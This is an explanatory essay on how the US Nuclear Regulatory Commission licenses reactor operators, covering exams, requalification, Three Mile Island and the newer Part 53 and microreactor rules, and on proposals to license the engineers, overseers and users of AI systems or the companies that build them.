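# Licensing AI Operators on the Model of Nuclear Reactor Operators

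## What must a person do to get and keep a reactor operator's license?

A reactor operator license from the United States government allows an individual to work the controls of one particular nuclear reactor. To get it, a person must train at the plant and pass a written examination and a practical test. Testing continues for as long as the license lasts. This system is one possible model for licensing the people who train or run powerful AI systems.

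A nuclear power plant splits uranium atoms in a chain reaction and uses the heat to make steam, which drives a turbine and a generator. A small crew runs the reactor from a control room, in shifts, day and night. They start it up and shut it down, raise and lower its power, watch the instruments and respond to alarms. Much of this work concerns reactivity, a measure of whether the chain reaction is growing, holding steady or dying away. The crew lowers reactivity by pushing control rods into the core, where they absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the reaction going, and raises it by pulling the rods out. At many plants the crew also adjusts the amount of boron, another neutron absorber, in the cooling water. After a shutdown, the crew must still make sure the fuel is cooled, because it keeps giving off heat and can melt if cooling fails.

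The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear power, licenses plants and operators separately. The plant's license covers its design, equipment and operating limits, and it goes to an organization, usually a power company, which the regulations call the facility licensee. An operator's license goes to a named person. A sound plant can still have an incompetent crew, and personal licenses let the NRC examine operators one at a time and take one off the controls while the plant keeps running. They also make operators individually answerable, since courts can penalize a license holder who breaks the rules.

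Those rules make up Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 10 CFR Part 55. eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* gives the text as it stood on July 16, 2026. NRC's February slides, *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), list Part 55 among the regulations under revision. In September, gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) reported that the agency had proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules, including more flexibility in licensing control room staff. The July text governs until a final rule takes effect.

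### Who needs a license

Part 55 defines controls as the apparatus and mechanisms whose manipulation directly affects the reactivity or power level of a reactor. An operator is a person licensed to manipulate the controls. A senior operator is also licensed to direct the licensed work of operators. Anyone the company puts in charge of that work needs a senior license, even if they never manipulate the controls themselves.

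Whether a person needs a license depends on whether the equipment they operate directly alters reactivity or power, regardless of their rank. A plant manager with thirty years in the industry may not move a control rod without a license, while a worker elsewhere in the plant may check pumps and open valves without one if they have no such direct effect.

The license requirement has exceptions for supervised work. A student may work the controls of a research or training reactor, and a trainee in an approved program may work those of a power plant, if a licensed operator or senior operator is present and directing them. Unlicensed workers may also move fuel into, out of or within the reactor vessel, but only with a senior operator present and in charge.

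### From application to examination

A reactor operator's license is personal, but an applicant needs an employer's support to get one. An authorized representative of the power company must ask the NRC in writing to examine the applicant, certify that the applicant has completed the company's own requirements, and show that the plant needs another operator. A person therefore cannot qualify independently and then look for a job at a plant.

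Training comes first, and the NRC favors a method called the systems approach to training. The company analyzes the job task by task, derives learning objectives that describe what trainees should be able to do after the course, and builds the course around them. Instructors check during the course whether trainees have mastered each objective. The company then watches how graduates perform in the real control room and revises the course accordingly. If the NRC has approved such a program and accepts its simulator, the company can certify that the technician completed the program. Otherwise, it must send the NRC details of the courses, the training at the plant, and the technician's experience of startups and shutdowns.

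Part 55 also requires the technician to perform at least five significant control manipulations that affect reactivity or power level. Examples include starting up the reactor, shutting it down, changing the boron concentration at power, and changing power by 10 percent or more while controlling the rods by hand. Some eligible exercises involve faults, such as a control rod in the wrong position or a breakdown in an automatic system that affects reactivity. Five is a low minimum, but the operating test later samples a much wider range of skills.

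The technician may perform all five on a plant-referenced simulator, which reproduces one plant's control room, including its consoles, and lets trainees use that plant's procedures. For this purpose, the simulator's models must match the most recent fuel load in the real core, because a core's behavior changes with its fuel and practice on a model of an old core could teach the wrong expectations. The company must keep testing the simulator throughout its life and correct any discrepancies it finds.

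A physician must also examine the applicant to determine whether their health could impair their work or cause errors that endanger the public. The NRC relies on the company's certification of the result, though it can grant a conditional license that accommodates a medical problem. If it refuses a license on medical grounds, the applicant may send a further medical report at any time.

### The written examination and the operating test

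The written examination for operators draws on 14 subject areas. A few are general science, covering how fission sustains itself, how heat moves through fluids, and how to work safely around radiation. Most concern the actual plant, including its core, cooling systems, safety systems, emergency equipment, radiation monitors, and operating procedures.

A candidate for a senior license must prepare for seven additional topics, which focus more on rules and judgment. They are the conditions in the plant's license; the technical specifications, or formal operating limits, and the reasons for them; the approvals needed to change the plant; radiation hazards; core loading; fuel handling; and how to assess plant conditions and choose the right procedure, including in an emergency.

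Question writers draw on the same job analysis that shaped the training and on the plant's own documents, including its safety analysis report and its Licensee Event Reports, in which the company notifies the NRC of reportable events. A candidate may therefore have to explain a fault that occurred at their own plant. NRC written examinations have long had 75 multiple-choice questions for operators and 25 more for senior operators. The usual pass mark is 80 percent, and senior candidates must also score at least 70 percent on the additional 25.

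The detailed standards for both tests appear in NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, known as NUREG-1021. Under Part 55, examiners use the version in effect six months before the examination date. For example, according to NRC's *Regulations and Guidance*, the agency issued Revision 12 on September 17, 2021, and it applied to examinations from March 17, 2022. Candidates used to take a separate, generic examination on reactor fundamentals, but Revision 12 moved that material into the site-specific examination.

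The operating test measures whether the candidate can do the job. Examiners test a sample of the 13 abilities listed in Part 55. The candidate may have to carry out checks before startup, take the reactor from shutdown to a set power level, identify an alarm and respond to it, or run the emergency cooling systems. Another item covers the plant's emergency plan, including the responsibility to decide whether to activate it, if the job carries that responsibility. The last item requires the candidate to work with the control room crew so that the crew follows procedures and stays within the plant's license.

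The test has two parts. In the walkthrough, an examiner assigns individual tasks, which NUREG-1021 calls job performance measures. In the other part, candidates work through scenarios, responding as a crew to unfolding events. This part normally takes place on a plant-referenced simulator, but the NRC may approve the use of another simulation device or the plant itself instead.

Scoring a scenario fairly is harder than scoring a multiple-choice test, and the result depends heavily on how examiners define success. An NRC correction to the standards, dated September 2022, gives the example of a critical task that requires the candidate to start a certain pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. A candidate who waited until pressure reached zero would still meet that standard, so examiners have to agree in advance on the limit beyond which the candidate has failed.

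They also grade errors by consequence. A mistake counts as a significant deficiency if, for example, it triggers an automatic protective system that a proper response would not have triggered. In its February slides, NRC listed tying grades more closely to safety significance among the improvements it had made to operator licensing.

### Who writes the tests, and what happens after a failure

A power company may write both the written examination and the operating test for its own candidates, and may proctor and grade the written examination. This looks like a conflict of interest, since the company wants its candidates to pass, and Part 55 contains several checks on it. The company must follow NUREG-1021. One of its authorized representatives must approve the drafts, and then the NRC must approve them before anyone takes the tests. NRC examiners conduct and grade the operating test. The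 NRC can also refuse to let a company write its own tests, or take over at the company's request, and in either case it prepares, proctors and grades everything itself. It always does so for research reactors and other reactors that do not produce power.

It is practical to let companies write the drafts because their staff know the plant's procedures and equipment in a detail that a federal examiner could hardly match. But the NRC then depends on its reviewers to catch a weak or easy draft. Under NUREG-1021, reviewers count the unsatisfactory items. In one worked example from the NRC correction, they mark 4 of 15 walkthrough tasks and 3 of 33 scenario events unsatisfactory, for a total of 7 of 48 items, or 14.6 percent of the draft.

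Part 55 also forbids applicants, operators and companies from compromising an examination. An act counts as a compromise, regardless of intent, if it affected the fair and consistent running of the test or would have done so had nobody caught it.

A candidate who fails may reapply two months after the NRC denies the application. The wait is six months after a second denial and two years after each later one, so a candidate must wait at least 32 months in total before a fourth application. Each new application must describe the extra training since the last attempt, and on the first retry the company must also certify that the candidate is ready. A candidate who passed only one of the two tests can ask the NRC to excuse them from repeating it.

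The NRC may waive some or all of the testing for an applicant who has had extensive operating experience at a comparable plant within the previous two years. The applicant must have worked competently and safely there and must have learned the new plant's procedures.

### Keeping the license

A reactor operator's license covers one facility and only the controls it names. The holder cannot transfer it to anyone else. It lasts six years, but ends sooner if the holder leaves the company or the company decides that the person no longer needs it. An operator who moves to another company's plant has to apply again, unlike a driver or doctor, who keeps the same license after changing employers.

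To remain active, a licensed operator at a power plant must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, in a crew position that requires a license. That comes to 56 or 60 hours, or between four and five hours a week. Someone whose main job is elsewhere in the plant can meet this requirement, but they must carry real responsibility on those shifts. An operator who falls short keeps the license but may not use it until they complete at least 40 hours of shift work under supervision, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts, and the company certifies that their qualifications are current.

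To keep a license, every operator and senior operator must pass a continuing program of training and examination called requalification. The company develops the program and the NRC approves it. Each cycle lasts at most 24 months, and the next follows promptly. Operators take a practical operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination in each cycle. Over a full six-year license, they take roughly six operating tests and at least three written examinations, in addition to the initial licensing exams.

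Part 55 sets out a standard program that lists 27 plant maneuvers and malfunctions. Operators must practice 12 of them every year and the rest every two years, where they apply to the plant's design. The annual exercises include startups, shutdowns, and losses of coolant, electrical power and feedwater (the water that a plant turns into steam). Crews can practice these on a simulator, the only sensible place for most of them. Senior operators get credit for directing an exercise as well as for performing it. A company may instead propose a program based on its own job analysis, subject to NRC approval.

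The company usually gives the requalification tests and certifies the results, although the NRC can administer them instead. If an operator fails, the NRC may require more training, and proof of it, before the operator returns to licensed work. The federal government therefore controls the first examination much more closely than the later ones, for which it mostly checks the company's program and samples its tests.

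Other conditions concern the operator's health and conduct. A physician must examine the operator every two years. If the operator develops a permanent condition that makes them unfit, the company must tell the NRC within 30 days of learning the diagnosis. Operators must report a felony conviction within 30 days. They may not use illegal drugs or drink alcohol inside a power plant's protected area, and they must take part in drug and alcohol testing. They also may not work under the influence of prescription or over-the-counter medicines that could impair their work.

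To renew the license after six years, the operator must have passed the requalification tests and remain in adequate health, and the company must still need the operator. The NRC also looks at the operator's record, including any violation notices or letters of reprimand.

Under Part 55, the NRC can revoke, suspend or modify a license for a material false statement in an application, a violation of the license or the regulations, or drug and alcohol offenses, including refusing to take part in testing. It can also do so for any conduct it judges a hazard to safe operation, which can include much that no rule names. Willful violations of many Part 55 requirements can also bring criminal penalties.

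### How the plant's duties fit with the operator's

Part 55 prohibits a person from working the controls without a license. Under a separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.54, the plant's license also requires the company to prevent this, apart from the supervised trainees and fuel handlers already described. If any other unlicensed employee moves a control rod, the employee and the company are each responsible for breaking a rule.

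The same regulation also covers equipment that can affect reactivity or power but does not count as a control. Workers may operate it only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator or senior operator at the controls.

The rules also require a plant with one operating reactor to have at least two senior operators and two operators on site for every shift. While the reactor is running, one senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls. A company without enough license holders cannot lawfully keep its reactor running, which is much of why the personal license matters in practice.

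In an emergency, a senior operator can also approve actions that depart from the plant's license and technical specifications. These rules normally bind everyone in the control room, but they cannot cover every accident. 10 CFR 50.54 therefore allows a departure when immediate action is needed to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would protect the public equally well is immediately apparent. At an operating plant, at least one licensed senior operator must approve the departure before the crew acts. A company executive without that license cannot give the approval.

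## Why are reactor operators licensed one by one, and when does the regulator stop requiring it?

Section 107 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the NRC to license reactor operators as individuals. The agency must set uniform licensing conditions, decide what qualifications operators need, issue their licenses, and suspend those licenses for violations. The Act defines an operator as any individual who manipulates the controls, so a power company cannot hold the license on behalf of its staff.

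The Act lets the NRC set different conditions for different classes of facility, and the agency's newest rules do so. But when a commenter on one of those rules asked the NRC to accept companies' own certification of their operators, the agency replied that the Act would not allow this, because it requires uniform conditions and each company would be setting its own (NRC, 2026).

Section 107 does not specify how hard the examination should be. That became a public question in 1979, when licensed operators misread an equipment fault and much of a reactor core melted.

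### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed. Rising pressure had opened a relief valve on the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. The valve should have closed almost at once, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it.

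The crew did not know this. A light on the control panel had gone out, which they took to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced cold water into the reactor. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rising. They had learned in training never to let that tank fill completely, because they needed a cushion of steam at the top to control the pressure. So they shut off one emergency pump and sharply cut the flow from another. The level was misleading, because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water up into the pressurizer while the reactor as a whole was losing it. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped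 from the plant.

President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its October 1979 report, *The Need for Change*, concluded that the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency cooling running. The commission put much of the responsibility on the people who had prepared the crew. The plant's training program met the NRC's standard, and its candidates scored above the national average on the NRC's examinations, but the commission judged that standard shallow. A candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass on the overall average. The crew's training simulator could not show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell, which was what they faced that morning.

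The commission also criticized the control room, where more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Some instruments that could have revealed the leak were out of sight behind the main panel. The industry had also had a warning in 1977, when the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators there cut back the emergency cooling too. That reactor was running at low power and wasn't damaged, but nobody passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

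The accident is therefore evidence against the way the NRC licensed operators in the 1970s, but not against licensing itself. The NRC had examined every operator on that shift and found them competent, but its test did not cover the kind of accident they would face.

### The reforms of the 1980s

Within a year, the NRC raised the examination's overall pass mark from 70 to 80 percent and required at least 70 percent in each section, so a candidate could no longer offset a failure on emergencies with good marks elsewhere. It also required plants to add a shift technical advisor, a person with engineering training who could help the crew diagnose abnormal conditions.

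Congress went further in section 306 of the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which gave the NRC one year to issue rules or guidance on training operators, supervisors, technicians and other plant staff. Congress asked for simulator training, operating tests on simulators, and requalification examinations run by the NRC.

The NRC took about four years to rewrite Part 55. The 1987 version created most of the current system, including examinations based on an analysis of the job and operating tests on simulators. It also extended the license from two years to six, but in return required every operator to pass a requalification examination conducted by the NRC during those six years. The agency dropped that requirement in 1994 and left most retesting to the companies, arguing that their programs had improved enough for it to rely on inspections.

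### What the evidence shows

Roughly nine in ten candidates typically pass the initial examination. It is hard to tell from this figure whether the exam is demanding, because companies put forward only people they have trained and judged ready, and most of them would pass even a demanding one.

The early requalification results are more informative, because the NRC was testing people who already held licenses and worked shifts. When it explained the 1994 change, the agency reported that the pass rate for individuals had risen from 83 to 91 percent by fiscal year 1991, and that the share of company programs it judged satisfactory had risen from 81 to 90 percent. At the start, about one working operator in six failed a test of the job they were doing, which is a good argument for retesting. The improvement is weaker evidence that operators got better, because companies were also learning what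 the NRC's test looked like and preparing people for it.

Personal licenses also let the regulator penalize individual operators as well as the company that employs them. In March 1987, after a tip, the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Control room staff, including supervisors, had been sleeping or otherwise neglecting their duties for months, especially on the night shift. In 1988 the NRC proposed fines of $1.25 million against the company and up to $1,000 each against 33 operators. The plant stayed closed until 1989.

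Because the operators at Peach Bottom held personal licenses, the NRC could penalize them as well as their employer. But the case also shows that an examination reveals little about conduct. The operators who slept on duty had passed theirs, and the senior operators whose licenses made them responsible for supervision had joined in or tolerated it.

None of these data show how many accidents licensing has prevented. Every commercial power reactor in the United States runs with licensed operators, so there is no comparable unlicensed fleet. Comparing periods also helps little, because after 1979 the industry also redesigned control rooms, rewrote its emergency procedures and set up its own body to inspect plants. In Britain and France the operating company authorizes control room staff, but those countries also differ in their reactors, companies and regulation. The case for individual licensing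 therefore rests mainly on reasoning about what a bad decision at the controls can do, and it is weaker for a reactor that stays safe whatever the operator does.

### Plants that do not depend on their operators

The NRC accepted this argument in Part 53 (text in eCFR), its new rules for advanced reactors, which it made final in March 2026. Part 53 divides plants into two classes. A self-reliant-mitigation facility meets its safety criteria without relying on human action to limit the effects of an accident. Every other plant is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility, and its operators still need individual licenses.

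To qualify as self-reliant, a plant must pass a five-part test when the NRC reviews its operating license:

- It must meet the safety criteria without counting on anyone to act during an accident.
- Its risk assessment must reach the same result for the whole range of events analyzed.
- The analysis that assigns safety functions to people or equipment must leave no required function dependent on human action.
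- Its safety features must withstand credible human errors, including both wrong actions and failures to act, and must not need a person to take over when equipment breaks.
- Its backup layers of protection must not depend on important human actions.

Given what happened at Three Mile Island, the requirement about human error matters most. The emergency cooling there started without human help, and the operators then turned it down. A plant whose crew could defeat its protection in that way would fail the test, however automated it was. NRC likewise told commenters that a high degree of autonomy is not enough if safe operation still relies on the operator. It also declined to add digital software and controls to its examples of acceptable protection, saying it wanted highly robust safeguards such as inherent features of the design.

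The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, suggested that a plant should qualify if it needed no operator for 72 hours. The NRC refused because an arbitrary period would not show that the reactor had reached a safe end state by itself.

The people at the controls of a self-reliant plant are called "generally licensed reactor operators." A regulation licenses everyone who meets its terms, so these operators never apply to the NRC or receive a license document. The table compares this arrangement with individual licensing.

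| | Existing plants (Part 55) | Part 53 plants that depend on human action | Part 53 self-reliant plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal application to the NRC | Yes | Yes | No |
| NRC approval of each initial examination | Yes | Yes | No, only of the examination program |
| Who gives the initial examination | The NRC gives the operating test; the company may give the written one | The NRC or the company | The company |
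| Retesting | Operating test every year, written examination at least every 24 months | At least every 24 months | At an interval the company proposes |
| Medical examination | Every two years | Every two years | None |
| Length of license | Up to six years | Up to six years | As long as the person holds the job |

Individual licensing also becomes more flexible under Part 53. The company designs the examination program around its own reactor and submits it to the NRC for approval. The regulation doesn't set a fixed list of subjects or a minimum of five control manipulations. The company also proposes how many operators each shift needs. The NRC still reviews each candidate's graded examination and decides whether to issue the license.

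Generally licensed operators keep substantial duties. They must be able to shut the reactor down, interpret its data, judge emergency conditions, send out maintenance staff, carry out the emergency plan and notify the authorities. They must keep the plant within its limits on operation and radioactive releases. The company has to train and test them under NRC-approved programs and send the agency their names every year. If an operator fails a requalification examination, the company must take them off the job until they pass a retake. The operators remain subject to drug and alcohol testing, and the NRC can suspend any one of them. The company must also make sure that the plant continues to pass the five-part test.

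### Microreactors and remote operation

In May 2026 the NRC proposed going further for very small reactors. Its *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) sets out a new Part 57 for designs that might power remote communities, military bases or industrial sites. The proposed test is simpler than the one in Part 53. A plant counts as operator-independent, and may use generally licensed operators, if its design shows that no operator action is needed to keep radiation doses within a set limit. An operator-dependent plant must have individually licensed operators.

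As NRC describes it, this test covers whether the plant needs an operator to act, but not whether an operator could do harm. The proposal handles harmful errors separately, through design requirements for any location where a credible mistake could push doses over the limit. That is weaker than Part 53, under which a plant vulnerable to such mistakes is ineligible for general licensing. Under the proposal, NRC would also stop approving training programs for generally licensed operators, though it would still inspect them and would approve the examination programs.

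Both sets of rules allow operators to work far from the reactor. After a commenter on the Part 53 rulemaking pointed out that operators might be off site, NRC required that they be able to start an immediate shutdown from wherever they are. One person may hold a license for several similar reactors in different places if the same company runs them all. In the microreactor proposal, NRC expects that some plants will have no staff on site and that operators at others will go very long periods without touching the controls.

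Under both Part 53 and the proposal, a reactor may also adjust its output automatically in response to an outside signal, such as demand on the electricity grid. The rules for existing plants do not permit this. An automatic system or a licensed operator must be able to block a requested change that would threaten safety. Part 53 still requires self-reliant plants to have enough generally licensed operators to monitor a fueled reactor continually and to keep one of them responsible for it at all times.

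The microreactor rule was due to become final by November 23, 2026, under Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025 to speed up reactor licensing. It was still pending on October 22, when an agency release, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), described a different rule, on the use of government test data, as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.

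The order also covers the rules for existing plants. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported a 553-page proposal in July, and gHale noted that the overhaul would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants. On September 3 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, said in its *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* that the NRC had nearly finished proposing the rules the order calls for. The flexibility in operator licensing is among these rules and is still only proposed, so Part 55 stays as it is for now.

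### Objections to the relaxation

In a submission on Part 53, New York State opposed the new class of operator, arguing that these operators should hold the same kind of license as other reactor operators and meet similar medical standards. The NRC answered that they do hold a license, granted by the rule itself, and that medical checks matter less because these operators are not expected to perform any safety function. New York also worried that plant-specific staffing plans would be hard for states and the public to follow. The NRC replied that the plans would be public and similarly organized.

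Hybrid Power Technologies, a company that filed many comments, wanted one person on every shift to have authority over the whole plant. It cited management's role in early nuclear accidents. The NRC called this requirement overly restrictive.

Other commenters thought the NRC had relaxed its requirements too little. The Nuclear Energy Institute saw no significant reduction in paperwork for generally licensed operators. The agency replied that these operators would not need applications, renewals or medical forms, and estimated that a plant using them would save about $2 million. The NRC also kept the simulator requirements, although another commenter argued that they made little sense where no safety function depends on the operator.

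New York's objection is stronger than the NRC's reply suggests, because generally licensed operators, like senior operators at existing plants, can approve a departure from the plant's license in an emergency. In the microreactor proposal, the NRC justifies this power by saying that it cannot predict every situation that might arise at a plant. But the analysis used to exempt the plant's operators from individual licensing is most likely to be wrong in an unforeseen emergency. The operator's judgment could then matter a great deal, and the NRC would not have examined that person individually.

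## Who has proposed licensing people who work with AI, and how does that differ from licensing companies or models?

No American law requires a person to hold a license to train or run an AI system. Most licensing proposals would license companies or approve particular models. A few would license people, but they differ on whether to license the engineers who build a system, the specialists who check it or the people who use it.

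None of these proposals is modeled on Part 55. The closest link is a footnote in the most detailed one, Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), which lists reactor operators with pilots and investment advisers as people the federal government already licenses. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, draws mainly on medicine.

### The people who build AI

Sharma proposes requiring AI engineers to get a license before they build commercial AI products. Congress would create a federal board to issue it. The license would cover the practice of AI engineering but not the science, so researchers in laboratories and contributors to open-source projects would not need one. Sharma compares them to doctors who are not practicing medicine when they study new treatments in a lab.

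The board would decide which work needs a license. Training a model would count, and configuring one probably would, but Sharma leaves open whether compiling training data or testing a finished model should. The answer may change over time, as it did in medicine when nurse practitioners took over work that only doctors used to do. The board could also create several tiers of license.

Applicants would have to complete a standardized education and demonstrate their competence. Sharma found that very few AI degree programs required courses in safety, security or ethics, and wants to make them compulsory. The board and professional associations would then write technical and ethical standards for each area of work. Sharma's benchmark is the DSM, psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which thousands of experts spent six years revising and testing for its fifth edition.

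Discipline would also work as it does in medicine. A colleague or a member of the public could report an engineer who, for example, failed to check training data for bias or privacy violations. The board would investigate and, in serious cases, hold a hearing. Penalties could include extra training, fines, limits on the engineer's work and loss of the license. Sharma worries that engineers would be too lenient with one another, and so suggests giving the board as many non-practicing members as practicing ones. Congress could also assign enforcement to a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission.

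Sharma's licensing scheme would also let injured people sue engineers for malpractice. American courts have refused to hold computer specialists to a professional standard of care, partly because no licensing law binds them to one. A licensed engineer could defend themselves with expert testimony that they had followed accepted practice, even if the result was bad. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors.

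Sharma focuses on engineers because many harms begin with decisions made while a system is being built. These decisions are hard to reverse later, and executives and regulators often don't understand them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools for diagnosis and prediction. A review Sharma cites examined 62 of them and found none fit for clinical use. An engineer who could lose a license over such work would have a strong reason to refuse an unsafe deadline, and could cite a professional duty if the employer objected.

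In an earlier essay, *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), Sharma also argued that licensing companies protects the largest ones, because skilled people have to work at companies that hold licenses. If engineers were licensed instead, they could leave and start a rival. A reactor operator's license, however, ends when the holder leaves the company.

The exemption for research is a weak point in the plan. Leading AI companies train their most powerful models in their own research labs, and they can use a model internally long before they sell it. If the board treated that work as research until a product was ready, some of the riskiest training would not require a licensed engineer.

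The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds that anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the licensing standards that apply to professional engineers. Because this requirement depends on danger rather than commerce, it would cover dangerous internal systems that Sharma's license might miss. But NSPE does not explain how to decide which systems have a direct impact, and as a society of engineers it has an interest in expanding its profession's role.

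In 2019, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt made a narrower suggestion, which was to start by licensing developers of higher-risk tools or tools for government, such as facial recognition for the police (recounted in Hadley, *Prioritizing Policies*, 2022). This would avoid having to define a single profession for everyone who works on AI. Mittelstadt also warned that developers can only do what their employers allow, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on engineers to refuse.

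### The people who oversee AI

Another approach leaves most engineers unlicensed and requires a licensed person to approve their work. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) calls this person an "AI Architect." Legislation would require an AI Architect to sign off on certain systems at set points in development and deployment, and again after any substantial change. The architect would make sure that someone had checked the data properly and would approve the company's explanations of how its system reaches decisions.

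The architect might work for the company, but professional duties would override the employer's instructions. NiFhaolain and colleagues compare the role to an in-house lawyer's. The law would protect architects from dismissal for an unwelcome decision. In return, they would be personally accountable for their judgment. A regulator could discipline them, a court could strike them off the register, and people harmed by their negligence could sue them. Compulsory insurance would help cover damages.

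NiFhaolain and colleagues looked at the 229 professions that Ireland regulates to show that this is an ordinary way to handle dangerous work. They found that 69 must carry insurance and that all 69 involve risks to people's health, safety or rights. They argue that AI creates the same risks. The comparison supports regulating the work in some way, but it doesn't show that a sign-off would catch a dangerous system. They suggest testing this by comparing projects that used an architect with projects that did not. Governments could begin by requiring an architect for the systems they buy.

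Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act is a milder version of this idea. It requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people do not need a license or an official examination. Their employer decides who is competent, and a regulator might review that choice only after something has gone wrong. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

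### The people who use AI

*The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal posted online, would require users of advanced AI systems to take an online course and pass a test. This would take five to twelve hours and cost little. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements, independent organizations would issue the licenses, and governments would audit them. Companies that offer advanced AI would have to check that each user held a license or face penalties.

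The proposal aims mainly to prevent deliberate misuse and mistakes by organizations. A short course could reduce the mistakes, but it would do little to stop someone who wants to cause harm, who could also pass the test. A background check might help, and the proposal cites evidence that background checks for gun buyers are associated with lower homicide rates, but it leaves them out to keep the license cheap and quick to introduce. It also borrows its definition of an advanced system from the EU's high-risk category, which depends largely on what a system is for, so someone who uses a general chatbot to plan a crime might not need a license.

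An essay in Time makes a similar case by pointing to the American military, which trusts young and often inexperienced people with dangerous equipment. Service members must complete courses, apprenticeships or oral examinations before they may steer a ship or fire a weapon. The military also qualifies whole units. An aircraft carrier's crew and its pilots, for example, must show they can work together. Some decisions need a senior person's permission even when the operator is fully qualified.

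The essay would apply this to AI by giving each qualified user an identification number for the most sensitive work, such as designing biological agents, and by qualifying organizations as well as individuals. It concedes that qualifications could shut some people out, add bureaucracy and vary from place to place, and that they might only slow a determined criminal. Limiting the requirement to sensitive work makes it more practical than licensing every user of an advanced system, because the regulator has far fewer people to vet and more reason to look closely at each one.

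### Unsettled standards and a poor record

A license is only as useful as the standard it enforces, and critics doubt that AI has one. The legal scholar Bryan Choi has explored treating software engineers as professionals in malpractice cases, but he is skeptical about doing the same for AI engineers because their field is young and has not agreed on how to do the work properly.

Sharma replies that this is a reason to create the profession, since a licensing board would push engineers to reach agreement. Other professions also work with incomplete knowledge. Doctors, for example, prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly why they work. Early standards could forbid the worst practices and become more demanding later. In a 2023 essay, Sharma points to material that a first standard could use, including basic statistics, tests for bias, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system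 misbehave.

This answer works better for discipline than for examinations. A board can recognize reckless work without agreeing on what the best work looks like, but an examiner needs to know the right answer, which reactor examiners can take from the plant's procedures and safety analysis. For the most powerful AI models, experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, so an engineer could follow every accepted practice and still produce a dangerous model.

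The history of licensing software engineers is also discouraging. Hadley notes that Texas began licensing them in 1998, with many exemptions and little enforcement, and that few other places showed interest. The main American computing society opposed the idea. A national licensing exam opened in 2013 and closed in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. In a comparison of nine AI policies, Hadley judged that licensing or certifying developers would face high barriers and attract few volunteers, and would have a medium impact if it happened.

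These ratings are one researcher's judgment, and the exam's failure mostly shows that people will not take a difficult test they don't need for their job. Reactor operators take theirs because they cannot work without it. Hadley still recommended that professional societies make a narrow license or certificate a high priority.

Licensing can also protect a profession more than the public. Sharma acknowledges that American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, and that state medical boards often lack the money to police doctors. A federal AI board would need a secure budget and members from outside the profession to avoid both problems.

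### Licensing a person, a company or a model

Reactor law regulates people, organizations and products. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, for example, the NRC certified the design of the two newest reactors, licensed a company to operate them, and licensed each person who works their controls. Three Mile Island shows why licensing operators is not enough, because a light on the control panel was misleading and examining operators could not have fixed it.

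Proposals for AI usually focus on one of these layers. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, focuses on companies. It proposes an independent federal agency that would license any developer that trains a model using more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations). The developer would have to submit plans for managing the model's risks, including a way to shut it down. Large data centers and developers who build applications on a licensed model would also need licenses. The agency could ban certain capabilities, such as improving other AI systems, even in models below the threshold.

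ControlAI would license companies, but whether a company needs a license would depend on a property of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) criticize such triggers in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. A threshold based on training misses models that become more capable by spending longer on each answer, and it soon covers ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. A trigger based on dangerous behavior would be worse in one respect, because it would give companies a reason not to look for that behavior.

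Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any developer that spends more than a set amount, for example $1 billion a year, on advanced AI research. They estimated that five to ten American companies work at this level. Regulators could then examine risks that no test of a single model would reveal, such as a stolen technical secret, an employee who sabotages safety systems, or two models that are dangerous only in combination. They do not argue specifically for licensing, and their approach would also work with milder rules. Its main gap is that it would miss a small company that obtains a powerful model without spending much.

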